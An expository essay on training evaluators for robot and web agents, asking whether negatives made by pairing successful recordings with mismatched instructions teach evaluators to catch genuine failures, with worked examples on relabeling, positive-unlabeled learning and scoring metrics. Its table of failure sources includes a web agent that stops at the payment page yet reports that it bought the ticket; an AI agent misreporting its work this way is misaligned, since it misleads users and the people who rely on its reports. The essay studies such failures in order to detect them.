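# Do negatives made by relabeling instructions teach evaluators to catch genuine agent failures?

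## Evaluators of agents and the shortage of recorded failures

An evaluator of an AI agent is a model that reads an instruction and a record of the agent's attempt to carry it out, then judges how the attempt went. The agent might be a robot arm given the instruction "put the pepper in the pot", or a program that operates a web browser given the instruction "book the 9:00 train". Developers use evaluators where a person would otherwise have to watch every attempt.

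An evaluator needs examples of both success and failure to learn the difference, but recorded data consist mostly of successes. An easy way to make up for the shortage is to take a successful recording and replace its instruction with one that the recording does not fulfil. The new pair counts as a failure, although nothing in the recording went wrong. Training on such pairs may not make an evaluator better at catching attempts that did go wrong.

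### What an evaluator takes in and returns

The record of one attempt is a *trajectory*: what the agent observed, what it did and how things ended. For a robot this is usually video from one or more cameras. For web agents, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, define it as the sequence of browser observations and actions, with the agent's stated reasoning beside each action. The trained system that chooses the actions is the *policy*, and a trajectory that a policy produced is also a *rollout*. (People produce trajectories too, by steering a robot to demonstrate a task.)

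*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 such systems for robots, describes the evaluator as a function that takes a context and a candidate and returns a score. The context contains the observations and the goal, and the candidate is the behavior being judged. Evaluators are also called reward models, success detectors, verifiers or judges, mostly depending on how someone meant to use the score.

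An evaluator's simplest output is a yes-or-no verdict. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) trained a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, to answer "Did the robot successfully…?" from short clips. A grade carries more information. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) grades the end of an attempt from 1 to 5. A 1 means that nothing relevant to the goal changed, a 3 means that the robot made good progress but violated a major requirement, and a 5 means that the final state meets every requirement. A progress score tracks the attempt moment by moment.

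An evaluator that is good at one kind of judgment may be poor at another. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The RoboReward model was among the best at identifying completed attempts but the worst of the specialized evaluators at detecting when a robot lost progress. For web agents, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that returns a process score and a separate outcome verdict. An agent that does everything right but is blocked by a login wall keeps its process score and fails on outcome.

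### Four jobs

In reinforcement learning, an evaluator scores each of the policy's attempts at a task, and training uses that score as a reward to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Evaluators are also used to select trajectories for training sets. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a filter for computer-use agents that keeps a trajectory only if it passes separate checks for correctness, efficiency and whether the agent consulted the user before critical steps. An evaluator can also replace a human examiner in measuring an agent's success rate, or trigger a retry. In *FC-SWE* (2026), a software agent gets a second attempt only after a verifier has rejected its first patch.

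A slow and careful check can do part of this work. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes one that makes tens of tool and model calls per trajectory. It costs roughly ten times as much as a judge that answers in a single call, so it suits filtering and reward better than interactive use. Lee and colleagues found their own labeling pipeline too slow to run inside reinforcement learning, so they used it to make training data for a small model that answers in one pass. Wan and colleagues see the same tradeoff across the field, where less can be learned about the task from a high score as verdicts become cheaper, earlier and more frequent. Developers who want a cheap, trustworthy evaluator have to train it well, and that training requires examples of failures.

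### Why recorded failures are scarce

Robot datasets developed around imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy demonstrations. A failed attempt, such as dropping a pepper, is harmful to copy, so collectors discard the recording. Open X-Embodiment, a pool of about a million real-robot demonstrations, is so uniformly successful that Lee and colleagues gave the top grade to every episode they took from it.

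Robot failures are also harder to collect than bad text from a language model. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, point out that a language model can generate bad text in bulk, whereas a robot has to fail in real time on hardware that can break, and that many robot failures are never made public. The shortage is easing somewhat. Liang and colleagues list RoboMIND, which has about 5,000 real failures annotated by cause, and the larger RBM-1M, which includes failed attempts among more than a million trajectories. RoboArena, a program in which people at several sites run policies on real robots and score the rollouts, also produces failures as a by-product, though only on one robot platform.

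For web agents, the bottleneck is instead identifying which attempts failed. Agents in early 2025 failed often. In ten of the eleven agent-benchmark pairings that Lù and colleagues compared, experts judged more than half of the attempts to be failures. Labeling takes a lot of work, and six experts had to review screenshots, actions and reasoning to label the 1,302 trajectories in the group's benchmark. Annotators can also miss failures. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators the reasoning of an automatic verifier, 16.6% of the outcome judgments flipped, nearly all of them from success to failure.

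### Three sources of negatives

A *negative* is a training example labeled "failure" or graded below full success. Developers get negatives in three ways, each of which the pepper and train examples can illustrate.

| Source | Robot: "put the pepper in the pot" | Web agent: "book the 9:00 train" |
|---|---|---|
| Relabeled negative | The whole successful video, now with the instruction "put the pepper on the shelf" | The whole successful booking, now with the instruction "book the 11:00 train" |
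| Rule-based corruption | The original instruction; the video stops while the gripper still holds the pepper | The original instruction; the recording stops before payment |
| Genuine failure | The gripper drops the pepper beside the pot | The agent stops at the payment page and reports that it has bought the ticket |

A *relabeled negative* keeps the recording but changes the instruction. This reverses an older technique, hindsight relabeling, which turns a failed attempt into a successful example by pairing it with an instruction that it did fulfil. A relabeled negative need not receive the lowest score. Lee and colleagues count the shelf instruction as partial progress, because the robot did handle the pepper, and count "clean the pot on the stove" as no success at all.

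*Rule-based corruption* keeps the instruction and damages the recording by a fixed procedure, such as cutting, reversing or perturbing it. A *genuine failure* arises while an agent is attempting the instruction it was given, and it can contain things that the other sources leave out, such as the web agent's false report of a purchase. Cutting a recording of a successful booking does not produce such a report. Lù and colleagues found that misleading statements like this lead evaluators to accept failed attempts.

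### Which mistakes cost more

A *false success* is a failed trajectory that the evaluator accepts, and a *false alarm* is a successful trajectory that it rejects. Lù and colleagues describe a false alarm in which a benchmark's rule rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because it required the exact answer "Acadia National Park".

False successes do more harm when the evaluator supplies the reward, because training pushes the policy toward whatever scores well. Wan and colleagues argue that even one rare region of wrong scores can make a reward unusable. In experiments in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019), random false positives in the reward damaged learning much more than random false negatives. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), agents whose instruction-following reward contained false positives did worse than agents with no instruction-following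 reward.

A filter for training data also needs to avoid false successes more than false alarms, because a false success teaches the agent to fail, while a false alarm only wastes a good example. *VLAW* (2026) describes a reward model that accepts a robot rollout for training only when it gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false successes. Stricter evaluators usually reject more real successes, though. When Rosset and colleagues put a newer language model inside an existing web judge, the share of failures it accepted on one of their test sets fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successes it rejected rose from 24% to 44%.

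False successes inflate an agent's measured success rate and false alarms deflate it, so neither error is safe when measuring agents. If the errors fall unevenly across agents, their ranking can reverse. On the WebArena benchmark, the experts in Lù and colleagues' study rated GPT-4o above Qwen2.5-VL, 42.3% to 33.3%, but under the benchmark's own rules GPT-4o scored lower, 25.6% to 29.5%.

When an evaluator's verdict triggers retries, a failure wrongly marked as a success leaves the traveler with no ticket and no second attempt. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the retry can change. In *FC-SWE*, every attempt starts from the original state of the code, so an unnecessary retry wastes only computation, but on a live booking site it might buy a second ticket.

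### Scoring the evaluator

Plain accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is a poor measure of an evaluator when most test cases are of one kind. In an invented example with ten pepper trajectories, evaluator A answers "failure" every time without examining them, while evaluator B examines them and makes two mistakes.

| | What happened | Truth | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pepper lands beside the pot | failure | failure | failure |
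| 2 | Gripper never closes on the pepper | failure | failure | failure |
| 3 | Onion goes into the pot | failure | failure | failure |
| 4 | Pepper rests on the rim | failure | failure | **success** |
| 5 | Pepper falls on the floor | failure | failure | failure |
| 6 | Pepper in the pot | success | failure | success |
| 7 | Pepper in the pot, slowly | success | failure | success |
| 8 | Pepper in the pot, second grasp | success | failure | success |
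| 9 | Pepper in the pot, arm blocks the view | success | failure | **failure** |
| 10 | Pepper in the pot, pot shifts a little | success | failure | success |

On lines 1 to 5 alone, A scores 100% and B scores 80%. A test set of only failures therefore ranks A, the worthless evaluator, first, and adding more failures would not fix this.

*Balanced accuracy* averages the share of successes an evaluator accepts and the share of failures it rejects. A gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.50, the same as a coin toss, and B gets (0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0.80. Du and colleagues report balanced accuracy because their test episodes contain very unequal numbers of successes and failures.

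The share of true successes in a filtered dataset depends on how often the policy succeeds, as well as on the evaluator's balanced accuracy. Suppose an evaluator accepts 80% of successes and 20% of failures. If the policy succeeds half the time, 80% of the attempts the evaluator accepts are successes. If the policy succeeds one time in ten, that share falls to 31%, although the evaluator's balanced accuracy is the same. This share is the evaluator's *precision*, and none of the 12 language-model judges that Lù and colleagues tested had precision above 70%.

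For grades, the usual measure is *mean absolute error*, the average distance between the predicted grade r̂ᵢ and the true grade rᵢ over N trajectories:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|

Lower error is better, and on a scale of 1 to 5 an error below 1 means that predictions are within one grade of the truth on average. Lee and colleagues have some evidence that this error matters in practice. Across three simulated manipulation tasks, more accurate reward models trained better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. But the measure doesn't distinguish grades that are too high from grades that are too low. A 3 for a pepper on the floor (true grade 1) and a 3 for a perfect placement (true grade 5) each add an error of 2, though the first rewards a failure and the second only underrates a success. A one-sided test set makes this measure uninformative too, since an evaluator that always returns 1 has zero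 error when every true grade is 1.

### The question in exact form

To test whether relabeled negatives help, researchers can train an evaluator on them and then have it judge attempts by agents that were really trying to follow their instructions, successes as well as failures. The evaluator should accept fewer of the failures than before without rejecting more of the successes. The second condition is needed because an evaluator that simply rejects more attempts of every kind would also accept fewer failures.

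Relabeled negatives probably cover too few kinds of failure. In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) trained an evaluator on equal numbers of true and relabeled pairs. They distinguish semantic misalignment, where the robot competently does something other than what the instruction asks, from control errors such as a bad grasp. Relabeling a competent demonstration can produce only semantic misalignment. Six of the seven robot failure types they list from earlier work are control errors, though this counts types, not how often each occurs. Liang and colleagues state that an evaluator can reject only the kinds of failed ending that its negatives covered.

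Grislain and colleagues regard misalignment as the harder thing to detect. An empty gripper is often visible without considering the instruction, whereas telling "lift the red block" from "lift the blue block" requires checking the words against the video. This is one reason to hope that relabeled negatives help, since an evaluator that has learned to make that check might also apply it to a pepper on the floor.

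## Turning a success into a failure by changing its instruction

Researchers first changed the instructions of finished recordings to turn failures into successes, the reverse of the method discussed in this section. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) trains a robot arm with a reward that depends only on whether an object ends up at its target. An untrained arm almost never gets the object there, so almost every attempt earns the same reward and the policy has little to learn from. The paper compares this to hockey practice, where a shot that misses the net on the right would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

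### Hindsight relabeling

The method needs a test for each goal that determines whether a given state satisfies it. The reward is 0 when the state passes the test and −1 when it does not. The method also needs a way to find, for any state, some goal that the state satisfies. Both are easy for pushing a box, because the goal is a position and the box is always at some position. The algorithm then runs as follows:

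1. Pick a goal and a starting state, and let the policy act until the attempt ends.
2. Store every step of the attempt (state, action, next state) together with the goal and the reward for that goal.
3. Pick one or more substitute goals. In the simplest version, this is the goal that the final state satisfies.
4. Store every step again with the substitute goal, and compute the reward afresh.
5. Train the policy on random samples of the stored steps, and start over.

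A failed attempt is valid data for the goal it reached because the goal affects only which actions the policy chooses, not how the world responds to them. A push that moves the box ten centimeters to the left does so whatever goal the arm was given. But the learning algorithm must be *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions the current policy would not have chosen for the goal that was reached.

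In a toy problem where the policy flips bits one at a time to reach a target string, a standard algorithm could handle strings of up to 13 bits, and adding hindsight relabeling raised that to 50. In simulation, the arm learned to push, slide and lift objects almost perfectly with relabeling, but learned none of these tasks without it. States that the arm reached later in the same attempt worked best as substitute goals, and states picked at random from the whole of training worked worst. The attempt usually never reached the randomly picked state, so most of those replays would be failures at the new goal too.

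The new labels in this method are always right, since a program compares the position of the box with the substitute goal. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) treats the method as a special case of asking which task a trajectory would serve best, and points out that people rarely care about reaching an exact goal state. No simple program can check whether a robot has met a goal written as a sentence, so *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a vision-language model. The model reviews a failed robot attempt, discards it if it contains only accidental motion, and otherwise writes an instruction that describes what the robot did. It then grades a group of attempts against the new instruction, with 1 for completed, 0 for failed and 0.5 for cases it cannot decide.

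### The inversion

Lee and colleagues call their procedure "inverse-HER", after Hindsight Experience Replay (HER). It pairs a successful trajectory with an instruction that the trajectory does not fulfil. They use these pairs to train an evaluator, whereas HER trains a policy.

If a video shows what a robot did with a pepper, almost any instruction that doesn't describe that action will make the video a failure. The simplest method is therefore to draw an instruction at random from another recording. *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (2021) trained a reward model on such random mismatches. Without them, the resulting agent's average success rate in simulation fell from 56% to 27%. Even crude negatives are useful because a model trained only on matching pairs can do well in training without using the instruction.

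(Robot researchers also use "counterfactual" instructions for a different purpose. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, have a model propose things a robot could have done at some point in a recording, and then generate new actions to match. Instruction and behavior agree in the result, so it is an extra success for training a policy.)

Random negatives can be too easy, though. An evaluator can reject "wipe the window" for a pepper video just because there is no window in it. *Video-Language Critic* (2024) warns that reward models in general may learn which objects are present, and not whether the robot completed the task, unless some of the failures come from similar scenes. Recordings in which nothing happens cause a similar problem. Annotators marked almost half of the episodes in the 2021 study's real-robot data as doing no task, and such episodes can crowd out the negatives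 that would teach an evaluator to tell instructions apart.

*CriticHack* (2026) gives an example of an evaluator that distinguishes only very different instructions. It used Robometer, a reward model for robots, to rescore 3,584 attempts at opening a particular drawer, with only the instruction changed. With "pick up the cup", the average success probability fell below 0.02 whatever the robot had done. But when the instruction named the other drawer in the scene, attempts that had opened the originally requested drawer scored higher than before, when they should have scored lower. Subtracting one score from the other did not help find the wrong-drawer failures either. A random success ranked above a random wrong-drawer failure only 19% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *CriticHack* concludes that Robometer distinguishes the category of task but not which drawer the instruction means,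 and that fixing this would require training data showing the same action on a different object.

### Drawing from the same category

Grislain and colleagues aim for that kind of closeness. In the relabeled half of their dataset, they replace the true instruction g* with a different one from the same category of task, so "rotate the red block right" can become "rotate the red block left" but not "turn on the light".

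They built their main dataset from CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with 34 tasks, which they sorted into six categories: lifting, rotating, pushing, opening or closing, placing, and lighting. For each task, CALVIN has about 150 demonstrations, which people recorded by steering the robot, and 11 wordings of the instruction. Its scenes always contain the same few objects, so a substitute instruction nearly always names something in view, and the evaluator has to check what the robot did with it.

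The same rule produces less uniform negatives from real recordings. Grislain and colleagues built a second dataset of about 6,000 training pairs from DROID, a collection of real-robot demonstrations, drawing each mismatched instruction at random from the same category. DROID covers many rooms and objects, so a substitute from another kitchen may well name an object that does not appear in the video. This makes the negative easy again, even though the verb is the same.

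The rule could also pick a new instruction that the trajectory happens to satisfy, and Grislain and colleagues describe no check for this. Each task has 11 wordings, so the new instruction could even be a paraphrase of the original. If a category has six tasks and the draw excludes only the exact original sentence, 10 of the 65 remaining sentences, or 15%, mean the same thing as the original. They may have prevented this by excluding the whole task, but their definition excludes only g* itself.

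### Writing instructions to order

Lee and colleagues have language models write new instructions for each video instead of drawing them from a pool. Each instruction is aimed at a particular grade on their scale of 1 to 5. The table applies the scale to a video in which a robot has put a pepper in a pot. The instructions at grades 1 and 3 follow the paper's examples. Those at 2 and 4 are invented, on the assumption that the pepper lies on its side and four other vegetables are still on the counter.

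| Grade | What the final state shows | Instruction paired with the video |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Every requirement met | Put the pepper in the pot (the original) |
| 4 | Right place and intent, one minor requirement missed | Put the pepper in the pot with its stem pointing up |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements violated | Put the pepper on the shelf |
| 2 | A small, insufficient change toward the goal | Put all five vegetables in the pot |
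| 1 | No change relevant to the goal | Clean the pot on the stove |

A small language model first corrects the spelling and grammar of the original instruction. GPT-5 mini then receives one frame per second of the video and describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state. It uses that description to plan a different way of falling short for each grade from 1 to 4, with each grade strictly closer to success than the one below. The small model turns the plan into one command per grade, and GPT-5 mini checks the commands against the video and the scale. If they are inconsistent, the procedure generates new ones.

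Much of the planning prompt is meant to exclude new commands that the robot's actions happen to satisfy. The new command must not follow from the original or be an easier part of it. For example, "pick up the pepper" is ruled out because a robot that put the pepper in the pot also picked it up. The new command also must not describe something that was already true when the video began. Commands at different grades must not paraphrase each other, and those at grades 3 and 4 must keep the original object and its name so that the evaluator cannot tell them apart by the noun alone.

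These are the most carefully chosen negatives of the three methods, but their labels still depend on a model's interpretation of the video. GPT-5 mini both describes the video and checks the finished pairs, so if it misjudges where the pepper landed, it may repeat the mistake when it checks the pair. Its grades on the finished benchmark were off by 0.69 on average. It also sees only one frame per second, so it can miss a brief slip or contact. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the training labels are not guaranteed to be correct. People checked only the test set, with one annotator per example, and removed the pairs whose grade they could not justify.

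### When the new instruction is true after all

A *mislabeled negative* is a relabeled pair marked as failure although the trajectory does satisfy the new instruction. Suppose a cup stands in the middle of a table with a plate to its left. The instruction is "move the cup left", and the robot slides the cup to the left until it stands next to the plate. Here are four substitutes for the instruction:

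| New instruction | Does the video fulfil it? | Label after the swap | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | No | Failure | Correct but trivial, as no drawer moves |
| Move the cup right | No | Failure | Correct, and the evaluator must track the direction |
| Move the cup beside the plate | Yes | Failure | Wrong, and teaches the evaluator to reject a success |
| Touch the cup | Yes | Failure | Wrong in the same way |

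The last line is easier to catch, because moving a cup by hand or gripper involves touching it. A model that reads only the two sentences could therefore exclude "touch the cup". Comparing sentences cannot exclude "move the cup beside the plate", because "left" and "beside the plate" mean different things and describe the same place only on this table. Finding that error requires checking where the plate is.

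Searching for harder negatives makes such errors more likely. "Open the drawer" almost never happens to be true of a video of a cup. An instruction about the same cup and the same kind of movement is true much more often, although it is also much more informative when it is false.

Even a few wrong labels can matter, because they concentrate where two descriptions fit one outcome. In a dataset with 50 true pairs and 50 relabeled ones, if 5 of the relabeled pairs are mislabeled, only 5 of the 55 fulfilled instructions carry the wrong label. But among pairs where two descriptions fit the outcome, the wrong labels could outnumber the right ones. An evaluator trained on them would tend to mark a success as a failure when a robot fulfills its instruction in a way that the demonstrator would have described differently.

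### A band of similarity

Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026), in *CounterAlign*, set limits on both sides. Their aim is to train a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. For this they build an evaluator that judges short stretches of movement, or *action chunks*, and not whole trajectories. It takes an instruction, the current observation and the next chunk of actions, and estimates whether they belong together. They argue that having large models write the instructions, as Lee and colleagues do, is expensive and inherits those models' weak grasp of space and physics. Instead they swap in other instructions from the same dataset, but only those whose similarity S to the original example lies within a band:

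θ_min < S < θ_max

Below the lower limit the negative would be trivial, and above the upper limit it might be no negative at all.

The similarity comes from the recordings and not from the wording. To compare an example with another instruction, the method goes through all the recorded moments that belong to the other instruction and keeps the best match:

S = max (S_o × S_a)

S_o is the cosine similarity of the two images after a neural network has turned them into lists of numbers. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point the same way, 0 when they have nothing in common, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. S_a compares the two chunks of actions step by step and multiplies the cosine similarities together. Multiplying makes S_a strict, since ten steps at 0.99 give about 0.90 but ten steps at 0.9 give only 0.35. It also means that two exactly opposite movements, which score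 −1 at every step, get +1 over an even number of steps, the same as a perfect match. Real robot actions have enough components that this is unlikely to happen in full, but Kondoh and colleagues do state that the measure is a heuristic.

The band protects only against coincidences that already occur in the dataset. In the cup example, it works if the dataset contains another recording of "move the cup beside the plate" in which the plate was also on the left. The images and movements would then be nearly the same, so the similarity would exceed the upper limit and the method would not use the instruction as a negative. If the plate were on the right in every such recording, the movements would differ, the similarity could fall inside the band, and the pair would then become a mislabeled negative.

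Kondoh and colleagues also use the pairs with instructions above the upper limit. They treat them as near-matches when training the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from an action.

### Learning from pairs of unknown status

The evaluator in *CounterAlign* also trains on examples with other kinds of swap. Some keep the instruction but replace the actions with a moderately similar chunk from another recording, and these count as negatives. Others replace both the instruction and the actions. If the new instruction is "move the cup beside the plate" and the new actions come from a recording of that task, the two may fit each other and the scene. Kondoh and colleagues therefore leave these pairs unlabeled rather than labeling them as failures, and use *positive-unlabeled learning*, which trains a classifier on known positives and unlabeled examples that may be positive or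 negative.

The method comes from Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*. Let π be the share of true matches among the unlabeled pairs. Three average losses can be measured directly:

- L_P⁺, the loss on known matches when the right answer is "match"
- L_P⁻, the loss on the same known matches if the right answer were "mismatch"
- L_U⁻, the loss on the unlabeled pairs if the right answer were always "mismatch"

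What the training needs is L_N⁻, the loss on true mismatches, and there is no clean sample of those. But the unlabeled pairs are a mixture of matches and mismatches, so

L_U⁻ = π L_P⁻ + (1 − π) L_N⁻

and therefore

(1 − π) L_N⁻ = L_U⁻ − π L_P⁻

The method treats every unlabeled pair as a mismatch, then subtracts the part of the loss that comes from matches hidden among them. Suppose 30% of the unlabeled pairs are matches, and the evaluator accepts 90% of the known matches and 36% of the unlabeled pairs. Counting every accepted unlabeled pair as an error would give 0.36. Hidden matches that the evaluator was right to accept account for 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 of this, so the error from true mismatches is 0.09.

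The subtraction can go wrong with a large neural network. The network can memorize the known matches and accept all of them, while it accepts only 20% of the unlabeled pairs. The estimate is then 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10, which is impossible for an error, and further training would push it lower still. Kiryo and colleagues stop this by setting a floor at zero:

L = π L_P⁺ + max(0, L_U⁻ − π L_P⁻)

One experiment tested the change by training a network to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labeled examples and 59,900 unlabeled ones. Without the floor, the loss on new digits fell and then rose. Adding the floor prevented the rise and gave the lowest final loss of all the methods compared.

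*CounterAlign* combines this loss with an ordinary one for the labeled negatives, weighted by λ, and adds a term that rewards the evaluator for staying less than certain:

L_total = λ L_labeled + (1 − λ) L − α H

H is the entropy of the evaluator's outputs, which is high when they lie near 0.5 and low when they lie near 0 or 1. Without this term, the outputs tended to collapse toward 0 or 1, which made them a poor reward.

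The mixture equation used to correct for hidden matches assumes that they resemble the known ones, which is only loosely true of robot data. In *CounterAlign*, the known matches are real moments from demonstrations, while the hidden ones combine the scene of one recording with the movements of another. The method also needs a value for π, but nobody knows how many of the doubly changed pairs are really matches. Some hidden positives are also hard to separate from negatives, a problem that *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) addresses. Near-equivalent instructions are likely to produce such positives.

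The experiments give some support for relabeling as a whole but little for this refinement. Kondoh and colleagues tested their policies in simulation on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that alters the tasks a policy trained on. When the benchmark changed what the robot had to do, the average success rate over its four suites was 25% for plain imitation, 31% for their reinforcement learning without any relabeling, and 41% for the full method. Adding the unlabeled pairs raised success on changed tasks by about 5 percentage points but lowered it by 3 to 4 points when the benchmark moved the objects instead. With 100 trials per setting, differences that small could be chance. These figures measure the trained policy's success, not how many genuine failures the evaluator would catch.

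### Competent behavior under the wrong instruction

Even a carefully chosen new instruction leaves the recorded behavior unchanged, and that behavior comes from a successful demonstration. In CALVIN and in most of the recordings that Lee and colleagues relabeled, the gripper grasps an object, moves it somewhere sensible and releases it, and the video runs until the task is complete. *CounterAlign* cuts its demonstrations into chunks, but the movement in each chunk is still skilled. Its swapped actions most resemble a failed attempt, because a reach that was right in one scene may miss the object in another. But no robot carries out the movement in the new scene, so the evaluator never receives an image of the empty gripper. Lee and colleagues also shorten some of their videos, but those keep their original instruction and so belong with rule-based corruption.

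Hindsight relabeling works because the goal influences only the actions. The same fact limits the inverse, relabeling a success as a failure. A robot trying to put the pepper on the shelf heads for the shelf, and if it fails, it may miss the grasp, drop the pepper on the way or stop short of the edge. The relabeled negative for "put the pepper on the shelf" instead shows a robot trying to put a pepper in a pot and succeeding without a mistake.

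## What an evaluator can learn from changed instructions alone

An evaluator trained on a mixture of true pairs and relabeled negatives learns whatever separates the two groups. Bayes' rule gives the exact form of the evaluator's best answer, which does not depend on whether the robot finished what it was attempting.

### What the training data reward

Let τ be a trajectory and g an instruction. In half of the training pairs, g is the instruction that came with the recording, and p(g|τ) is the probability that a recording like τ comes with g. In the other half, some rule picks a wrong instruction, and q(g|τ) is the probability that it picks g for τ. Both halves contain the same recordings, so τ is equally common in each. The probability that a given pair is a true one is then

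P(true | τ, g) = p(g|τ) / (p(g|τ) + q(g|τ))

Dividing this by the probability that the pair is a relabeled one, and taking the logarithm, gives the log-odds:

log-odds = log p(g|τ) − log q(g|τ)

Under the usual training loss, no evaluator can do better on these data than one that outputs exactly this. (With ν relabeled pairs for every true one, all the log-odds fall by log ν, which makes the evaluator stricter but does not change the order of its scores.)

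Each recording τ appears as often with a wrong instruction as with its own, so the frequency of τ cancels. An evaluator that saw only the videos could therefore do no better than chance, however closely it examined the robot's grasp. With genuine failures, by contrast, an empty gripper is evidence of failure even without the instruction.

The formula is an instance of a general result. Gutmann and Hyvärinen's *Noise-contrastive estimation* (2010) introduced a way to model data by training a classifier to tell them from artificial noise. Their longer paper, *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012), proves that with unlimited data the classifier's log-odds become the log-ratio of the data's density to the noise's density. It also explains that if the noise is too unlike the data, the classifier can succeed without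 learning much about the data's structure, which is why similar instructions make better negatives.

Reinforcement learning uses the same formula for goals. *C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020) trains a classifier to distinguish states that an agent later reached from random states, and derives the same ratio for the best classifier. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that the exponential of the resulting score is proportional to the agent's chance of reaching the goal. The positive examples in that work are states that the agent reached, whereas in a relabeled dataset they are sentences that somebody attached to a demonstration. An evaluator trained on a relabeled dataset therefore measures how strongly a sentence is associated with a recording, not the agent's chance of reaching the goal.

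If the wrong instructions are drawn at random from the whole dataset, q(g|τ) is p(g), the overall frequency of the instruction. The log-odds are then log p(g|τ) − log p(g), which is the *pointwise mutual information* of recording and instruction. It is high when an instruction appears much more often with this kind of recording than with recordings in general. *ViSA* (2026) restates the result for a related loss, in which one true example competes with several false ones. The best score for that loss is the same, plus a term that depends only on the recording. This score can rank instructions for one recording, but it may not correctly rank recordings for one instruction, as selecting the best of several attempts requires.

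The cup that slid left until it stood beside a plate shows how far this quantity is from fulfilment. The frequencies below are invented.

| Instruction g | p(g given this video) | p(g) overall | Best evaluator's probability of "true pair" | Does the video fulfil it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the cup left | 0.70 | 0.020 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Move the cup beside the plate | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.98 | Yes |
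| Touch the cup | 0 | 0.010 | 0 | Yes |
| Open the drawer | 0 | 0.030 | 0 | No |

The second instruction scores slightly higher than the first only because it appears less often elsewhere. "Touch the cup" is true of the video but scores as low as "open the drawer", because nobody describes such a video that way.

The derivation also covers only the kinds of recording that the dataset contains. Gutmann and Hyvärinen point out that their method can infer nothing about regions without noise samples. A dataset of successes contains no video of a pepper falling on the floor, in either a true pair or a relabeled one. The evaluator will still return a verdict on such a video, but that verdict depends on how the network generalizes from the recordings it was trained on.

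### Two blocks and two rules

Suppose a dataset has two instructions, "lift red" and "lift blue", and every video ends with a block in the air. An evaluator might learn to accept any attempt in which the robot touched the named block, or only attempts in which the robot also lifted it.

| Video | Instruction | Label | Touched the named block? | Touched and lifted it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot lifts red | Lift red | Success | Yes | Yes |
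| Robot lifts red | Lift blue | Failure | No | No |
| Robot lifts blue | Lift blue | Success | Yes | Yes |
| Robot lifts blue | Lift red | Failure | No | No |

Both rules fit every label, and a million more videos of the same kind would not separate them.

Suppose the evaluator now judges 50 successes and 50 genuine failures. In 40 of the failures, the gripper touches the named block but doesn't grasp it, and in the other 10, the robot goes for the wrong block. The touch rule accepts all the successes but catches only the 10 wrong-block failures, so its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.60. The lift rule catches all 50 failures and scores 1.00.

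The touch rule's score depends heavily on how the robot fails. With 40 wrong-block failures and 10 missed grasps, the same rule would score 0.90 and look like a good evaluator.

The training data can separate the rules only if they include a video in which the robot touches a block without lifting it. This could be a genuine failure or a successful demonstration of another task. If the dataset also contained "push red", pairing a pushing video with "lift red" would create a relabeled negative that contradicts the touch rule. Relabeling can therefore teach an evaluator something about completion when the finished state of one task looks like the unfinished state of another.

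Random swaps across a varied dataset will sometimes produce such pairs. The same-category rule that Grislain and colleagues use never produces this one, because it gives lifting instructions only to lifting videos. The rule requires the evaluator to make finer distinctions between objects and directions, but it removes the contrasts between lifting and pushing. Some of their other categories do include opposite outcomes. For example, "Open the drawer" can be paired with a video in which the drawer ends up closed, but the robot in that video still closes it competently, without the handle slipping from its gripper.

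Custom-written instructions can also ask for more than the robot did, as when Lee and colleagues pair a video of one pepper with a command about five vegetables. Such pairs teach an evaluator to notice missing results, but they would not distinguish the two rules here. If the new instruction were "lift both blocks", both rules would reject the pair, because the robot touched and lifted only one block.

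### The argument for transfer

Grislain and colleagues nevertheless expect training on relabeled pairs to help with control errors such as a missed grasp. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Detecting either kind of failure requires checking whether the observed motion matches the instruction.
2. Training on relabeled pairs teaches a model to make that check.
3. Training on relabeled pairs therefore carries over to control errors.

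The first premise is plausible because "matches" can mean either that the motion fulfils the instruction or that it fits this instruction better than others. A robot that reaches for the red block and misses has not fulfilled "lift red", but its motion fits "lift red" better than "lift blue" or "open the drawer". The two kinds of failure require the same check only if "matches" has the first meaning, but the log-odds above measure something much closer to the second.

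They themselves note that an empty gripper can often be seen without considering the instruction, which counts against this premise. An evaluator could catch many control errors without the skill that relabeled pairs are supposed to train, and learning that skill might not teach it to look for an empty gripper.

The second premise has better support. Before training, the base model, PaliGemma 2, was right on 47% of the simulated test pairs with one camera view, which is no better than guessing. After training, it was right on 91%, so it clearly learned to compare videos with instructions in some way. But the test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs, and in the two-block example a model using either rule would get a perfect score on such a test.

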